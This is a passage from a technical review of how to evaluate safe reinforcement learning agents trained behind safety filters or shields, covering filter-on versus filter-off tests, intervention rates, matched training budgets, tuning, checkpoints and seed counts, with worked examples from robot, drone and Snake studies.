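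Some baselines never meet their limits. Sauer trained agents to steer a small robot around hazards and ended each episode at the first violation, so the limit was a maximum crash probability. PPO-Lagrangian crashed in about half of its episodes whether the limit was 0.394, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01, much like unconstrained PPO. CPO met the limits of 0.25 and 0.1, though with lower returns, and no method solved the task at 0.01. Sauer tuned the settings only for 0.394, which may have hurt performance at the stricter limits. Still, a researcher who used PPO-Lagrangian as the only constrained baseline could have wrongly concluded that constrained methods cannot reach 0.1.

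Stopping training too early has a similar effect. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, CPO had a much lower return than the filtered agents after 100,000 steps of a navigation task, but eventually matched them when trained to convergence. Beating an agent that missed its limit shows only that training behind the filter did better than a failed run, so a study should report each constrained agent's measured cost beside its limit, along with its success rate and how λ changed during training.

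### Filters left on in published comparisons

Ascari and colleagues compared their shield with a Lagrangian agent that used the same PPO algorithm and the same high-level actions, such as walking to the next intersection. This is a closer match than most studies offer. The shield estimates how likely each action is to finish safely and shifts the policy's probabilities toward the safer ones. On the larger map, agents whose shield learned these estimates during training had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agents, averaged over ten seeds. But the shield was on throughout and the study reports no test without it, so the violation count cannot show which actions the policy would choose without the shield.

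*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares a shielded PPO agent with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in tasks that include grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man. Its shield permits a small, fixed risk of reaching an unsafe state, between 0.001 and 0.05 depending on the task, which makes its target closer to that of a constrained method. The shielded agent stayed within the bound and earned more reward than the other two. Those agents seemed to learn the constraint but did not optimize the reward, possibly because they converge slowly when the safety requirement is strict. Here too, the shield stayed on in the final test, so the test did not measure how safely the shielded agent could act alone, as it did for the constrained agents.

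Gadipudi and colleagues switched the filter off, but they mainly compared their method with Yang and colleagues' combination of a filter and a safety reward, which is not a constrained method. A direct test would run a filter-trained agent and a Lagrangian agent in the same episodes, both without a filter, and compare their success at equal violation rates.

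## The same policy tested with its filter on

The comparisons so far compare the filter-trained agent with one that trained differently, so tuning and luck in training can affect the result. An evaluator can avoid this by testing one frozen policy twice, once with its filter on and once with it off. If both tests use the same start states, only the filter changes, and the gap between the two scores measures how much the policy depends on it. The second test requires no extra training.

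### The on/off gap

For success, the gap is

S(filter, on) − S(filter, off).

For violations, the order is reversed, so that a positive gap always means the policy does worse alone:

V(filter, off) − V(filter, on).

The violation gap usually adds little to the filter-off test, because a working filter keeps V(filter, on) near zero, which makes the gap roughly V(filter, off). Success and return are more informative, because nobody knows in advance how well the policy and filter will perform the task together.

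Hamilton and colleagues test for dependence by looking for such a gap in return and success. The table gives their results for PPO agents and the implicit simplex filter, which switches to a backup controller.

| Task | Training | Success, on | Success, off | Return, on | Return, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Filter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 987.8 | 987.6 |
| Pendulum | Filter+penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 987.6 | 987.9 |
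| 2D docking | Filter | 0.92 | 0.34 | 2.0 | −22.4 |
| 2D docking | Filter+penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| 3D docking | Filter | 0.50 | 0.44 | −33.3 | −23.5 |
| 3D docking | Filter+penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with the filter alone succeeded almost two-thirds less often when tested without it. In three-dimensional docking, agents that also received a correction penalty did equally well with or without the filter. The pendulum agents showed no gap, but that task was too easy to reveal one.

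The three-dimensional agents trained without a penalty had a success gap of only 0.06, but this does not show that they were independent of the filter. Without it, they broke the speed limit about 152 times in an average episode of 215 steps. With the filter on, their return was even lower, at −33.3. Each intervention subtracts only 0.001 points and a failed docking subtracts 1, so most of the negative return must come from deductions for speeding. The filter apparently failed to enforce the speed limit for these agents. Because a gap can be small when the filter-on score is poor, an evaluator should check that the filter works before interpreting the gap.

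Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed determines whether an agent becomes dependent. They cite the larger standard deviations in the rows where dependence appeared. For the two-dimensional agents trained without a penalty, the standard deviation of success rose from 0.27 with the filter to 0.47 without it. But any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 34% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.47. The figure would be the same whether three or four agents nearly always docked and the rest never did, or all ten docked on a third of their attempts.

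Separate results for each seed would show whether some seeds produce independent agents or every agent docks a third of the time. In the first case, an engineer can train ten agents and keep one that passes, but in the second, training more won't help.

### Equal returns with and without the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure eight in five seconds. At each of 250 steps, it earned exp(−2x²), where x is its distance in metres from the target position, so the highest possible return was 250. The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so a quadrotor that followed the path perfectly would leave the region. The filter simulated the next 20 steps and changed the requested thrusts as little as possible while ensuring that a safe route remained available.

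The experiments used PPO with five seeds for each setting and tested the finished policies from 100 start states that the filter had certified as safe. The standard agents trained without a filter, and most received a penalty for violations. The filter-trained agents also started their training episodes from safe states and received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The returns below exclude all penalties.

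| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | On minus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | −21.9 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | −20.7 |
| Standard | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | −11.9 |
| Standard | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | −7.7 |
| Filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 201.4 |
| Filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 182.9 |
| Filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.0 |
| Filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.1 |

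The standard agents scored higher without the filter, probably in part because they could then follow the outer edge of the figure eight. The agents trained with the filter and small correction penalties could barely follow the path without it. The gap disappeared at a penalty weight of 10.

An agent can earn the same return with its filter off and still be unsafe, because the return measures only how closely the drone follows the path. Every agent in the study violated the constraints when the filter was off, including those with correction weights of 10 and 100. Larger penalties led to fewer violations, and with the filter on there were none.

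The policy was also less reliable with the filter off, which the mean return does not show. At a weight of 10, the standard deviation of the return was 14.0 with the filter on and 50.0 with it off. A drone could produce the filter-off figure by failing completely, with a return of zero, on one flight in twenty and averaging about 222 on the others. Its mean return would still be about 211, the same as with the filter. Reporting the worst flights as well as the mean would reveal such a pattern.

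### Why the gap needs a control

A filter can improve any imperfect policy, including one that trained without it. In the Snake experiment, the agent trained behind the plain shield won 906 of 1,000 games when tested with a shield and 698 without one, a gap of 208. The agent trained without a shield won 913 with one and 870 without, a gap of 43. If the shield would have added 43 wins for the first agent even if it had trained without one, only the other 165 are attributable to its training behind the shield.

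This calculation is a difference of differences:

D = [S(filter, on) − S(filter, off)] − [S(none, on) − S(none, off)].

For Snake, D is 0.208 − 0.043 = 0.165, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.21. As in the earlier Snake comparison, the interval accounts for chance in the test games but not for variation between training runs.

The same four scores can be grouped by test condition instead:

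D = [S(none, off) − S(filter, off)] − [S(none, on) − S(filter, on)].

For Snake, D is 0.172 − 0.007 = 0.165. The two agents scored almost equally well with the filter on, so D is nearly the same as the ordinary filter-off comparison with the unfiltered baseline. D is more informative when the filter-on scores differ. Suppose the filter-trained linen cart reaches the ward on 95% of trips with its filter and 70% without, while the baseline cart reaches it on 60% and 50%. D is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so filter training made the cart more dependent on the filter. But the filter-trained cart is still the better choice for running without one.

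Interpreting D as dependence caused by filter training requires three assumptions. One is that the two training runs were otherwise comparable, which any comparison with the unfiltered baseline also requires. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' agents don't meet this condition, because the filter-trained ones also had safer start states and a different penalty.

The comparison also assumes that, without any dependence, the filter would add the same number of successes for both agents. This is doubtful when one agent fails much more often than the other. In Snake, the shield cut the unshielded agent's games without a win by a third, from 130 to 87. The same proportional cut in the shield-trained agent's 302 such games would add about 100 wins. That would leave 108 wins of its 208-win gap attributable to shield training, instead of 165. We can't tell from the data which calculation is right, so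 a study should report all four scores.

The last assumption is that an unfamiliar filter doesn't handicap the baseline. *Turning Safety into Competence* shows how large this handicap can be. In its simulated attack-and-defence game between four-legged robots, agents trained without a filter, in episodes that ended at the first violation, won 68.1% of their games, but only 46.0% when the researchers gave them a filter for the test. A filter that disrupts the baseline like this makes the baseline's gap negative, which increases D even if the filter-trained agent doesn't depend on its filter.

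The quadrotor results can be misread in a similar way. The filter-trained agent with a weight of 10 has a gap of 0, and the standard agent without a penalty has a gap of −21.9, so their gaps in return differ by 21.9. This difference could reflect caution rather than mild dependence on the filter. The standard agent may gain from the filter's removal because it can then leave the allowed region, and the filter-trained agent may gain nothing because it has learned to keep more closely to the limits. Counting violations in both tests would help distinguish dependence from caution.

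### Dependence in agents that never had a filter

The dependence test needs a control because agents trained without a filter can also perform better with one on. In Hamilton and colleagues' full results for two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with no filter or penalty succeeded 73% of the time with the implicit simplex filter and 27% without it. These agents would fail the test, although Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in agents trained with a filter. The table compares the gaps for all four filters, using agents trained without a penalty.

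| Filter | No filter in training: on / off | Gap | Filter in training: on / off | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Implicit simplex | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Explicit ASIF | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Implicit ASIF | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

For the implicit simplex filter, most of the drop from 0.92 to 0.34 also appears in agents that trained without a filter. The remaining 0.11 could easily be due to chance, since the untouched baseline's success with the filter off varied from 0.20 to 0.47 across the four experiments. The two ASIF filters, which use projection, provide much stronger evidence that training caused dependence, because their values of D are more than four times as large and nearly equal.

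The results differ for agents trained with penalties. With the implicit simplex filter, penalty-only agents succeeded 91% of the time with the filter on and 93% with it off. Filter+penalty agents succeeded 73% of the time with it on and 46% with it off, so D is 0.29. Part of that difference may come from the much larger penalties that the penalty-only agents received.

### Intervention rates

Many studies report how often the filter intervenes and treat a falling rate as a sign that the agent is learning to be safe. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as

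IR = E[1(π(s) ∉ C(s))], with s drawn from d,

where π(s) is the requested action, C(s) is the set of actions the filter accepts, and the term in brackets equals 1 when the filter has to intervene. The distribution d covers only the states that the policy visits with the filter on.

A policy can have a very low intervention rate and still fail every time it runs without the filter. Suppose the linen cart takes 400 steps to reach the ward and makes one unsafe request per trip, at the top of the stairs. The filter stops the cart for one step, and the policy then turns toward the ward. The intervention rate is 1 in 400, or 0.25%, but without the filter the cart falls on every trip.

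The share of episodes with at least one intervention is more useful. Runs with and without the filter are identical until the first intervention, as in Wagener and colleagues' guarantee. If the filter blocks every action that would lead to a violation, a cart whose filter intervenes on 3 trips in 100 should therefore fall on at most about 3 trips in 100 without it. The cart whose filter intervenes once per trip scores 100%, which correctly indicates the danger. The share is only an upper limit, because a cautious filter also blocks actions that would have been harmless.

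This reasoning fails if the filter and the evaluator define a violation differently. In three-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter, Hamilton and colleagues' filter+penalty agents triggered one intervention in 1,000 filter-on episodes. With the filter off, they averaged 1.16 violations per episode. A policy that the filter almost never corrects should fly the same way in both tests, so the agents probably committed these violations with the filter on as well. The filter probably allowed slight speeding that the evaluator counted as a violation. The published results list interventions for the filter-on tests and violations for the filter-off tests, so readers can't check this directly.

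A filter can also intervene often on a policy that commits few violations without it. In two dimensions, the explicit ASIF filter intervened 135 times per episode on agents trained with only a violation penalty, but those agents committed 1.2 violations per episode without the filter. A projection filter starts limiting the approach well before the spacecraft reaches the speed limit, so a high intervention rate may mean only that the filter is more conservative than the policy.

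Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, took a decline in the filter's corrections as evidence of learning. Their simulated car had to drift, or slide sideways, through a long curve without losing control. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose the curvature for the car to follow and adjusted an estimate of the road's friction. The filter then changed the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the path and close to the right heading.

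The study compares the requested and filtered curvatures in three episodes, one each from early, middle and late in training. In the first, the filter made large corrections, but the car still drifted so far from the path that the episode ended early. The corrections were smaller in the second episode and smaller again in the third. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent was learning to produce safe actions. They suggest that engineers could remove the filter after enough training if computing time is limited.

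The plots show that the agent's requests moved closer to the filter's outputs, but this could happen without the agent learning much about safety. The training algorithm added random noise to the agent's actions and reduced it over time. That reduction alone would shrink the filter's corrections. The filter also favoured smooth changes in curvature, so it could alter a jerky request that was safe. These alterations would also have shrunk as the requests became smoother.

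The study did not test the filter-trained agent with the filter off, so its results cannot support the suggestion to remove the filter. The filtered planner's average distance from the path was 26% smaller than that of a planner trained and tested without a filter, but the two planners differed in both training and testing. Testing the filter-trained agent without the filter would separate these effects and show whether removing the filter is reasonable.

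Intervention counts are more informative when separated by cause. The shield in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) has one check for resource budgets and another for physiological limits such as glucose levels. The paper interprets constant budget interventions as a sign that the policy has not learned to limit its resource use. If nearly all interventions are physiological, it concludes that the policy manages its resources correctly. The first conclusion is fairly well supported, because the policy made the bad requests while the shield was on. The second applies only to the situations that arose with the shield on.

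### Judging the policy and filter together

Some researchers argue that a policy's dependence on its filter isn't a fault. If the filter will always be on, the policy and filter form one system, and V(filter, on) and S(filter, on) are the scores that matter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take this view and warn against removing the filter, even from agents trained with correction penalties.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives this position a theoretical basis. It starts with the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever, Ω*. In each of these states, the safe actions A_safe(s) are those that are certain to keep the system inside Ω*. A perfect filter φ has two properties:

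- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every requested action a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The filter must therefore block every unsafe action and allow every safe one. By the theorem, training with such a filter is always safe, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

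The proof rests on a simple equality. Let q(s, a) be the value of executing action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

max over all a of q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over a in A_safe(s) of q(s, a).

On the left, the agent may request any action, but the filter executes only safe ones. On the right, the agent chooses directly from the safe actions. The same actions can be executed in both cases, because the filter never produces an unsafe action and the agent can get any safe action by requesting it. Since this holds in every state, the two problems have the same optimal values.

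The result also requires that training starts inside Ω*, that neither the environment's rules nor the filter changes over time, and that rewards are bounded. The algorithm must still explore enough to converge. The hardest condition to meet is the perfect filter. According to the paper, standard methods for computing one do not scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions, while the agents in its experiments received 40 or 72 inputs. The experiments therefore used learned approximations, one of which let some violations through. Zhang and colleagues apply the same theorem to their own method and note that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of their learned filter.

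Even with a perfect filter, the theorem covers only the executed action φ(s, a), not what the policy does alone. Many requests can lead to the same executed action. Beside the cliff, the safe and unsafe requests both return 8 with the filter on, so a policy that always requests the safe action and one that always requests the unsafe action are both optimal, and the theorem applies equally to both. With the filter off, the policy that requests the unsafe action always falls, while the other never does. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) concludes that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee, so the shield must stay in place. A filter-off test could still find that a particular policy is safe enough alone, but the theorem would not support that finding.

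Recent systems keep the filter on after training. Zhang and colleagues' policy and filter achieved a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the unfiltered return on a simulated humanoid that had to walk while avoiding a protected area. In the symmetric game from *Turning Safety into Competence*, where each robot tries to reach the other's line first, policies trained and tested with the same filter won 76.5% of games.

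The right way to find out whether such a system benefits from training with the filter is to compare S(filter, on) with S(none, on), because both agents are then tested with the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* makes this comparison. Adding the filter to agents trained without it raised the share of games they played safely by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates in the symmetric game by no more than 7.4 points. The best of these agents won 53.5% of its games. This is good evidence that training with the filter produced a more capable system, although the study did not test that system without its filter.

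Whether it is better to train with the filter or add it afterwards can depend on the training budget. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), policies with a built-in safety filter made 108 flights through narrow mazes at each budget. With the smallest training set, policies trained with the filter reached the goal 102 times, compared with 60 for policies that received it only after training. With larger budgets, adding the filter afterwards worked better.

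Evaluating the system as a whole is reasonable as long as the filter is reliable. If it might fail, the filter-off score helps in choosing between policies that score almost equally with it on. The quadrotor policy trained with a correction weight of 1 had a return of 214.1 with its filter, slightly above the 210.7 at a weight of 10. Without the filter, the first policy's return fell to 31.2, while the second's stayed at 210.7. If the filter were missing on a fraction p of flights, the first policy's average return would be 214.1 − 182.9p, so an engineer who cared only about return should choose the second policy if p exceeds about 1.9%, or one flight in 54. Both policies violate constraints without the filter, so the choice also depends on how often and how badly each one does so.

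## Matching samples, computation and tuning

Testing one frozen policy with its filter on and off takes only one training run. Every other comparison takes at least two, so evaluators have to decide how much training each agent gets. If the filter-trained linen cart trains for longer, or its designers put more effort into tuning it, it may end up safer for reasons unrelated to the filter.

### What can be held equal

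| Held equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Environment steps | Which agent learns more from the same amount of interaction? |
| Episodes | Which agent learns more from the same number of attempts? |
| Gradient updates | Which agent learns more from the same number of changes to its network? |
| Wall-clock time | Which method gives the better policy by a deadline, on given hardware? |
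| Filter computation | Do the overrides help, apart from the information the filter calculates? |
| Violations in training | Which method gives the better policy for the same amount of damage? |
| Tuning trials | Does one method win only because its designers tried more settings? |

No experiment can hold all seven equal, because a filter changes how long episodes last, how long each step takes and how often violations happen. In the earlier example, 40,000 training steps gave the unfiltered cart about 400 short trips that ended in falls, and the filtered cart 100 full-length ones. If a step takes 1 millisecond without the filter and 5 with it, the unfiltered cart trains for 40 seconds and the filtered cart for 200. The filtered cart would need 160,000 steps to make 400 trips, but it could take only 8,000 steps in 40 seconds. The number of falls can match only if the unfiltered cart stops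 training before its first fall.

Equal steps are the best default for testing whether training behind a filter made the policy safer, because each step gives the learner one new piece of data. Any unfiltered practice the filter-trained agent gets before the test counts toward its total. The same runs can also be used to compare filter-off scores at equal episodes, updates, seconds or violations, if the training code logs these running totals each time it tests the policy. Matching filter computation requires an extra agent trained with a silent filter, and matching tuning requires extra runs for both methods.

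### Steps and episodes

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* plots the deep Q-learning results of its Snake experiment against training steps. It explains that the shield keeps the snake from losing, so shielded games last longer, especially early on, and a plot against the number of games would favour the shield.

The bias can be large even when the filter has no effect on learning. Suppose both carts learn equally well from each step and reach a 90% success rate after 80,000 steps. The filtered cart's trips last 400 steps, so it reaches that rate in 200 trips. The unfiltered cart's trips average 200 steps over the same period, so it needs 400 trips. On a plot of success rate against trips, the filtered cart seems to learn twice as fast.

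The same paper did plot reward against games in its earlier experiment with a simpler Q-learning agent. The shielded agent's reward was high from the start, but the plot does not separate the effect of its extra steps from that of the shield's protection.

A filter can lengthen episodes even when the policy stays the same. In two-dimensional docking, Hamilton and colleagues tested PPO agents that had trained with no filter and no penalty. The agents' episodes averaged 261 steps without a filter and 451 with the explicit simplex filter, probably because the filter slowed the approach and prevented some crashes.

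Comparing agents after the same number of episodes favours whichever agent has longer episodes, with or without a filter. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. The first agent may look like a much faster learner in the second episode, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience. They recommend running every agent for the same fixed number of steps, which also keeps the experiment's running time predictable when poor agents have very long episodes.

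Training the policy and its baselines for the same number of episodes is the right choice when the number of attempts is the main constraint, for example if a porter has to push the cart back to the laundry room after every trip.

### Steps and updates

Training two agents for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee that they learn equally, because algorithms differ in how often they use each step. PPO usually updates its network after a fixed number of steps, so two PPO agents trained for the same number of steps also get the same number of updates. If the updates instead come after a fixed number of episodes, the filtered agent gets fewer of them because its episodes are longer.

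With off-policy algorithms, how often the agent reuses each stored step also matters. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) calculate this for the SAC agents in *CRAX*, a set of safe reinforcement learning tasks that run on graphics processors. The agents collect 2,048 steps at a time and then make 32 updates on 1,024 samples each, so they use each step 32 × 1,024 / 2,048 = 16 times on average. A study that compares a filter-trained SAC agent with an unfiltered one should keep this ratio the same for both.

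The rule for recording actions can give the filtered and unfiltered agents different amounts of data for the same number of steps. If the rule stores both the requested and the executed action, each correction adds two entries to memory. When the filter corrects 30% of steps, the filtered agent gets an average of 1.3 entries per step, while the unfiltered agent gets 1. With the same number of updates, the filtered agent learns from more entries but uses each one less often.

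### Steps and seconds

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both steps and time in their simulated quadrotor task, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Their fastest-learning standard agent (violation penalty 0.01) needed 1.8 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as their fastest-learning filter-trained agent (correction weight 10). But each training step took 5 times as long with the filter, 13.5 milliseconds instead of 2.7, so the filter-trained agent took 5 / 1.8 ≈ 2.8 times as long to reach that return.

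The result depends on the target return. The same filter-trained agent reached 80% of its final return in one-seventh as many steps as the standard agent. Each of its steps took 5 times as long, so it was still 1.4 times faster in wall-clock time. The filter therefore sped up early training, but the standard agent caught up before either reached a return of 200.

Training with a filter takes less wall-clock time when it reduces the number of steps by a larger factor than it increases the time per step. If it cuts the number of steps by a factor of 1.8, a filtered step can take up to 1.8 × 2.7 ≈ 4.9 milliseconds, which leaves about 2.2 milliseconds for the filter. This filter added 10.8 milliseconds per step because it solved an optimization problem over the next 20 steps each time. A filter five times faster would have made the total training times with and without it roughly equal.

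A slower simulator also narrows the gap. To prepare for flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained agents in a simulator that included the drone's onboard software. Each step took about 14 milliseconds without the filter and 16 with it. They attribute the smaller gap to the slower simulation, but the filter also ran faster, adding only about 2 milliseconds per step, probably because it looked 10 steps ahead instead of 20 and used a simpler model of the drone. If training with the filter again needed 1.8 times fewer steps, it would be about 1.6 times faster in wall-clock time.

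When the simulator is fast, even a quick filter can add substantially to training time. Tomilin and colleagues' PPO agents trained at 621,000 steps per second across thousands of parallel simulations, or about 1.6 microseconds per step. A filter that added another 1.6 microseconds per step would double the training time.

A filter can often be designed to need less computation. Yang and colleagues used a formula instead of an optimizer, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a control barrier function could have made their own filter much faster. A formula is harder to use when several constraints apply at once, because the filter must first determine which of them limit the action. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) proposes assuming that the same constraints limit the action as at the previous step, checking this with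 little computation, and searching again only if the assumption is wrong. In a simulated aircraft, the filter had to search at only 8 of 3,000 steps.

Some of the work a filter requires happens before training starts. A suitable barrier function can be difficult to find. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier shield, for a game of similar size, that took about six hours to compute in advance. Measuring time only from the first training step would leave out those six hours. The shield only has to be computed once, though, so the time matters less if the designers train a hundred agents with it.

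None of these timings show how quickly training with the filter produces a policy that is safe without it, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report results with the filter off only for the finished policies.

### Violations suffered in training

On a real robot, the number of accidents may limit training long before the number of steps or the training time does. The standard quadrotor agents with a penalty of 0.01 violated a constraint on 78% of their training steps, compared with 0.22% for the filter-trained agents with a correction weight of 10. The filter-trained agents' rate was above zero because the filter's constraints were slightly soft. If these rates held and the designers could tolerate only 1,000 steps in violation, the standard agent would have to stop after about 1,300 steps and the filter-trained agent after about 455,000.

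That is a strong argument for the filter if an engineer has to train on hardware. But it is a poor way to find out what the policy learned from the filter, because the standard agent would have had almost no training. Measuring the filter's effect on learning requires a baseline that completes its training, which usually means working in simulation and reporting the violations separately.

A single total hides when violations happened and how severe they were. Tomilin and colleagues measure the average amount by which an agent's cost exceeds its limit d during training:

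overshoot = average of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d,

where C(t) is the cost per episode of the policy after t steps. A score of 0.5 means that the cost was, on average, half the limit too high. (With a limit of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so a study of filters should report the excess cost itself.) On a task where a simulated humanoid has to respect a speed limit, all but one of the four constrained methods they compared exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. P3O, a method that raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, learned fastest on average but also had the most overshoot on nearly every task. An evaluator who looked only at final scores would see neither result.

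### Equal conditions and equal tuning

Two agents can train for the same number of steps and still get different amounts of useful training. Hamilton and colleagues found three unfair practices in earlier studies, involving start states, crashes and tuning, that can all have this effect. Their finding is a reason to check for all three, but they don't name the studies or say how much each practice contributed to the improvements that vanished after correction.

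Continuing after a crash wastes part of the ordinary agent's step budget. If the unfiltered cart falls at step 100 and lies at the bottom of the stairs until step 400, three quarters of its data come from the stairwell. In 40,000 steps, it spends 10,000 in the corridor, while the filtered cart spends all 40,000 there. Ending each trip at the fall would give both carts the same amount of corridor practice.

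However, ending episodes at every violation would be a mistake in other tasks. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this with a quadrotor, the ordinary agents failed to learn. The target path runs slightly outside the allowed region, so an accurate flight would soon have ended. A drone that leaves the region can recover and continue, so the episode should continue.

Start states also affected the quadrotor's step counts, since only the filter-trained agents always started from certified safe states. In an ablation, safe starts significantly improved learning, so part of the 1.8-fold reduction in steps may come from the starts rather than from filtering actions. Giving the standard agents the same starts would have separated the two effects.

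A single tuning setting can reverse a ranking. PPO's clip setting limits how far each update can move the policy. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, where a simulated robot pushes a block to a goal, three constrained versions of PPO earned rewards of 25 to 34 with the clip at 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised all three to about 81, ahead of a competing method that had previously beaten them. The clip setting has nothing to do with safety, but if a comparison lowered it only for the filtered agent, readers could easily credit the filter for the improvement.

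Hamilton and colleagues avoided unequal tuning by using established settings for each algorithm and task in every training condition. This is simple and transparent, but it can favour the ordinary agent if earlier researchers chose the settings for training without a filter. Tuning each method separately is fairer if both get the same effort, but effort can be measured by number of trials, coverage of the possible settings or computing time. If the designers try four learning rates and four clip values for the baseline, they have 16 combinations to test. Also trying four correction weights for the filtered agent makes 64. With only 16 trials, the filtered agent's search is much coarser, but with 64, it gets four times as many chances to score well by luck. If each filtered run also takes five times as long, equal computing time would allow the baseline 80 trials for every 16 of the filtered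 agent's.

A reasonable compromise is to give both methods the same number of trials, let the designers choose how to use them, and publish the number. Patterson and colleagues recommend tuning with several runs per setting and then checking whether the best value lies at the edge of the range tried. If the baseline does best at the smallest clip value tried, a smaller one might have done better, so the search should continue.

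### Why one checkpoint can mislead

Even in a well-tuned run, one checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) can be much better or worse than its neighbours. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) restarted from each trained PPO policy many times, applying one further update with a different random batch of data each time. On a simulated two-legged walker, the returns after that update had a standard deviation of 799 points. A version of PPO that penalizes extreme return estimates cut this to 196 with comparable final returns, which suggests that much of the spread came from the training method rather than the task.

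*For SALE* (2023) shows that training curves averaged over many seeds look smooth even when individual runs are unstable. Individual TD3 runs often drop sharply in performance from one evaluation to the next, even late in training.

Filter-off scores may be especially unstable. Under the naive recording rule, requests of 0.4 and 1 metre per second near the stairs have the same result, so training doesn't favour either. Random updates can move the policy's requests back and forth across the safe limit while the filter-on return stays flat. An evaluator who watches only the filter-on curve might conclude that training has settled, then save a policy whose filter-off score depends on when it was saved.

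Evaluators should therefore run the filter-off test throughout training and plot the scores as a curve. The Snake experiment did this, and the unshielded agent stayed clearly ahead of the shielded ones, so its final lead probably did not come from a lucky checkpoint. It could still have come from a lucky training run.

A curve also reveals whether the result depends on when training stops. Suppose the two carts have these filter-off scores:

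| Steps | V(filter, off) | V(none, off) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 80,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 120,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A study that stopped at 80,000 steps would find that filter training halved the violations, and one that stopped at 120,000 would find that it doubled them. Both findings would be correct, but the full curve shows that filter training made the policy safer early on and less safe by the end. Hamilton and colleagues plotted such curves with the filter on and off. With the explicit simplex filter, the filter+penalty and penalty-only agents learned at about the same rate and reached similar scores, so stopping earlier would not have changed the conclusion much.

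Studies that need a single score use different rules for choosing it. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* always used the final model, after 200,000 steps, rather than the best one so far. This prevents researchers from picking a favourable checkpoint, but the final one can still be unusual. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) averaged each run's last several checkpoints. In a typical run of its deep Q-learning agents, scores over the last 20 checkpoints had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the task and version. Scoring only the final checkpoint made the runs look more different from one another. An average describes the training method well, but an engineer still has to test the particular policy that will be installed.

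### Seeds and intervals

Policies vary between training runs, so a study that makes a claim about a training method has to measure its sample size in runs, not test episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference, Δ, and on the standard deviation between seeds, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

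n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, works this out for a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many seeds earlier comparisons would have needed. Under random disturbances, Yang and colleagues' robot trained with both the filter and the safety reward beat the reward-only robot by 4.1 points. Confirming that gap would take about 9 seeds per method if σ, the standard deviation across seeds, is 3 points, and about 24 if it is 5. The 17-point gap in Snake would need only about 6 seeds per method, even if σ were 10 points. Estimating σ requires running several seeds, so a small pilot study should come first.

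Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each to measure how quickly the 95% confidence interval narrows as seeds are added. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed little after that, and on the hardest tasks it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds. Three seeds, the number used in several of the filter studies, can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

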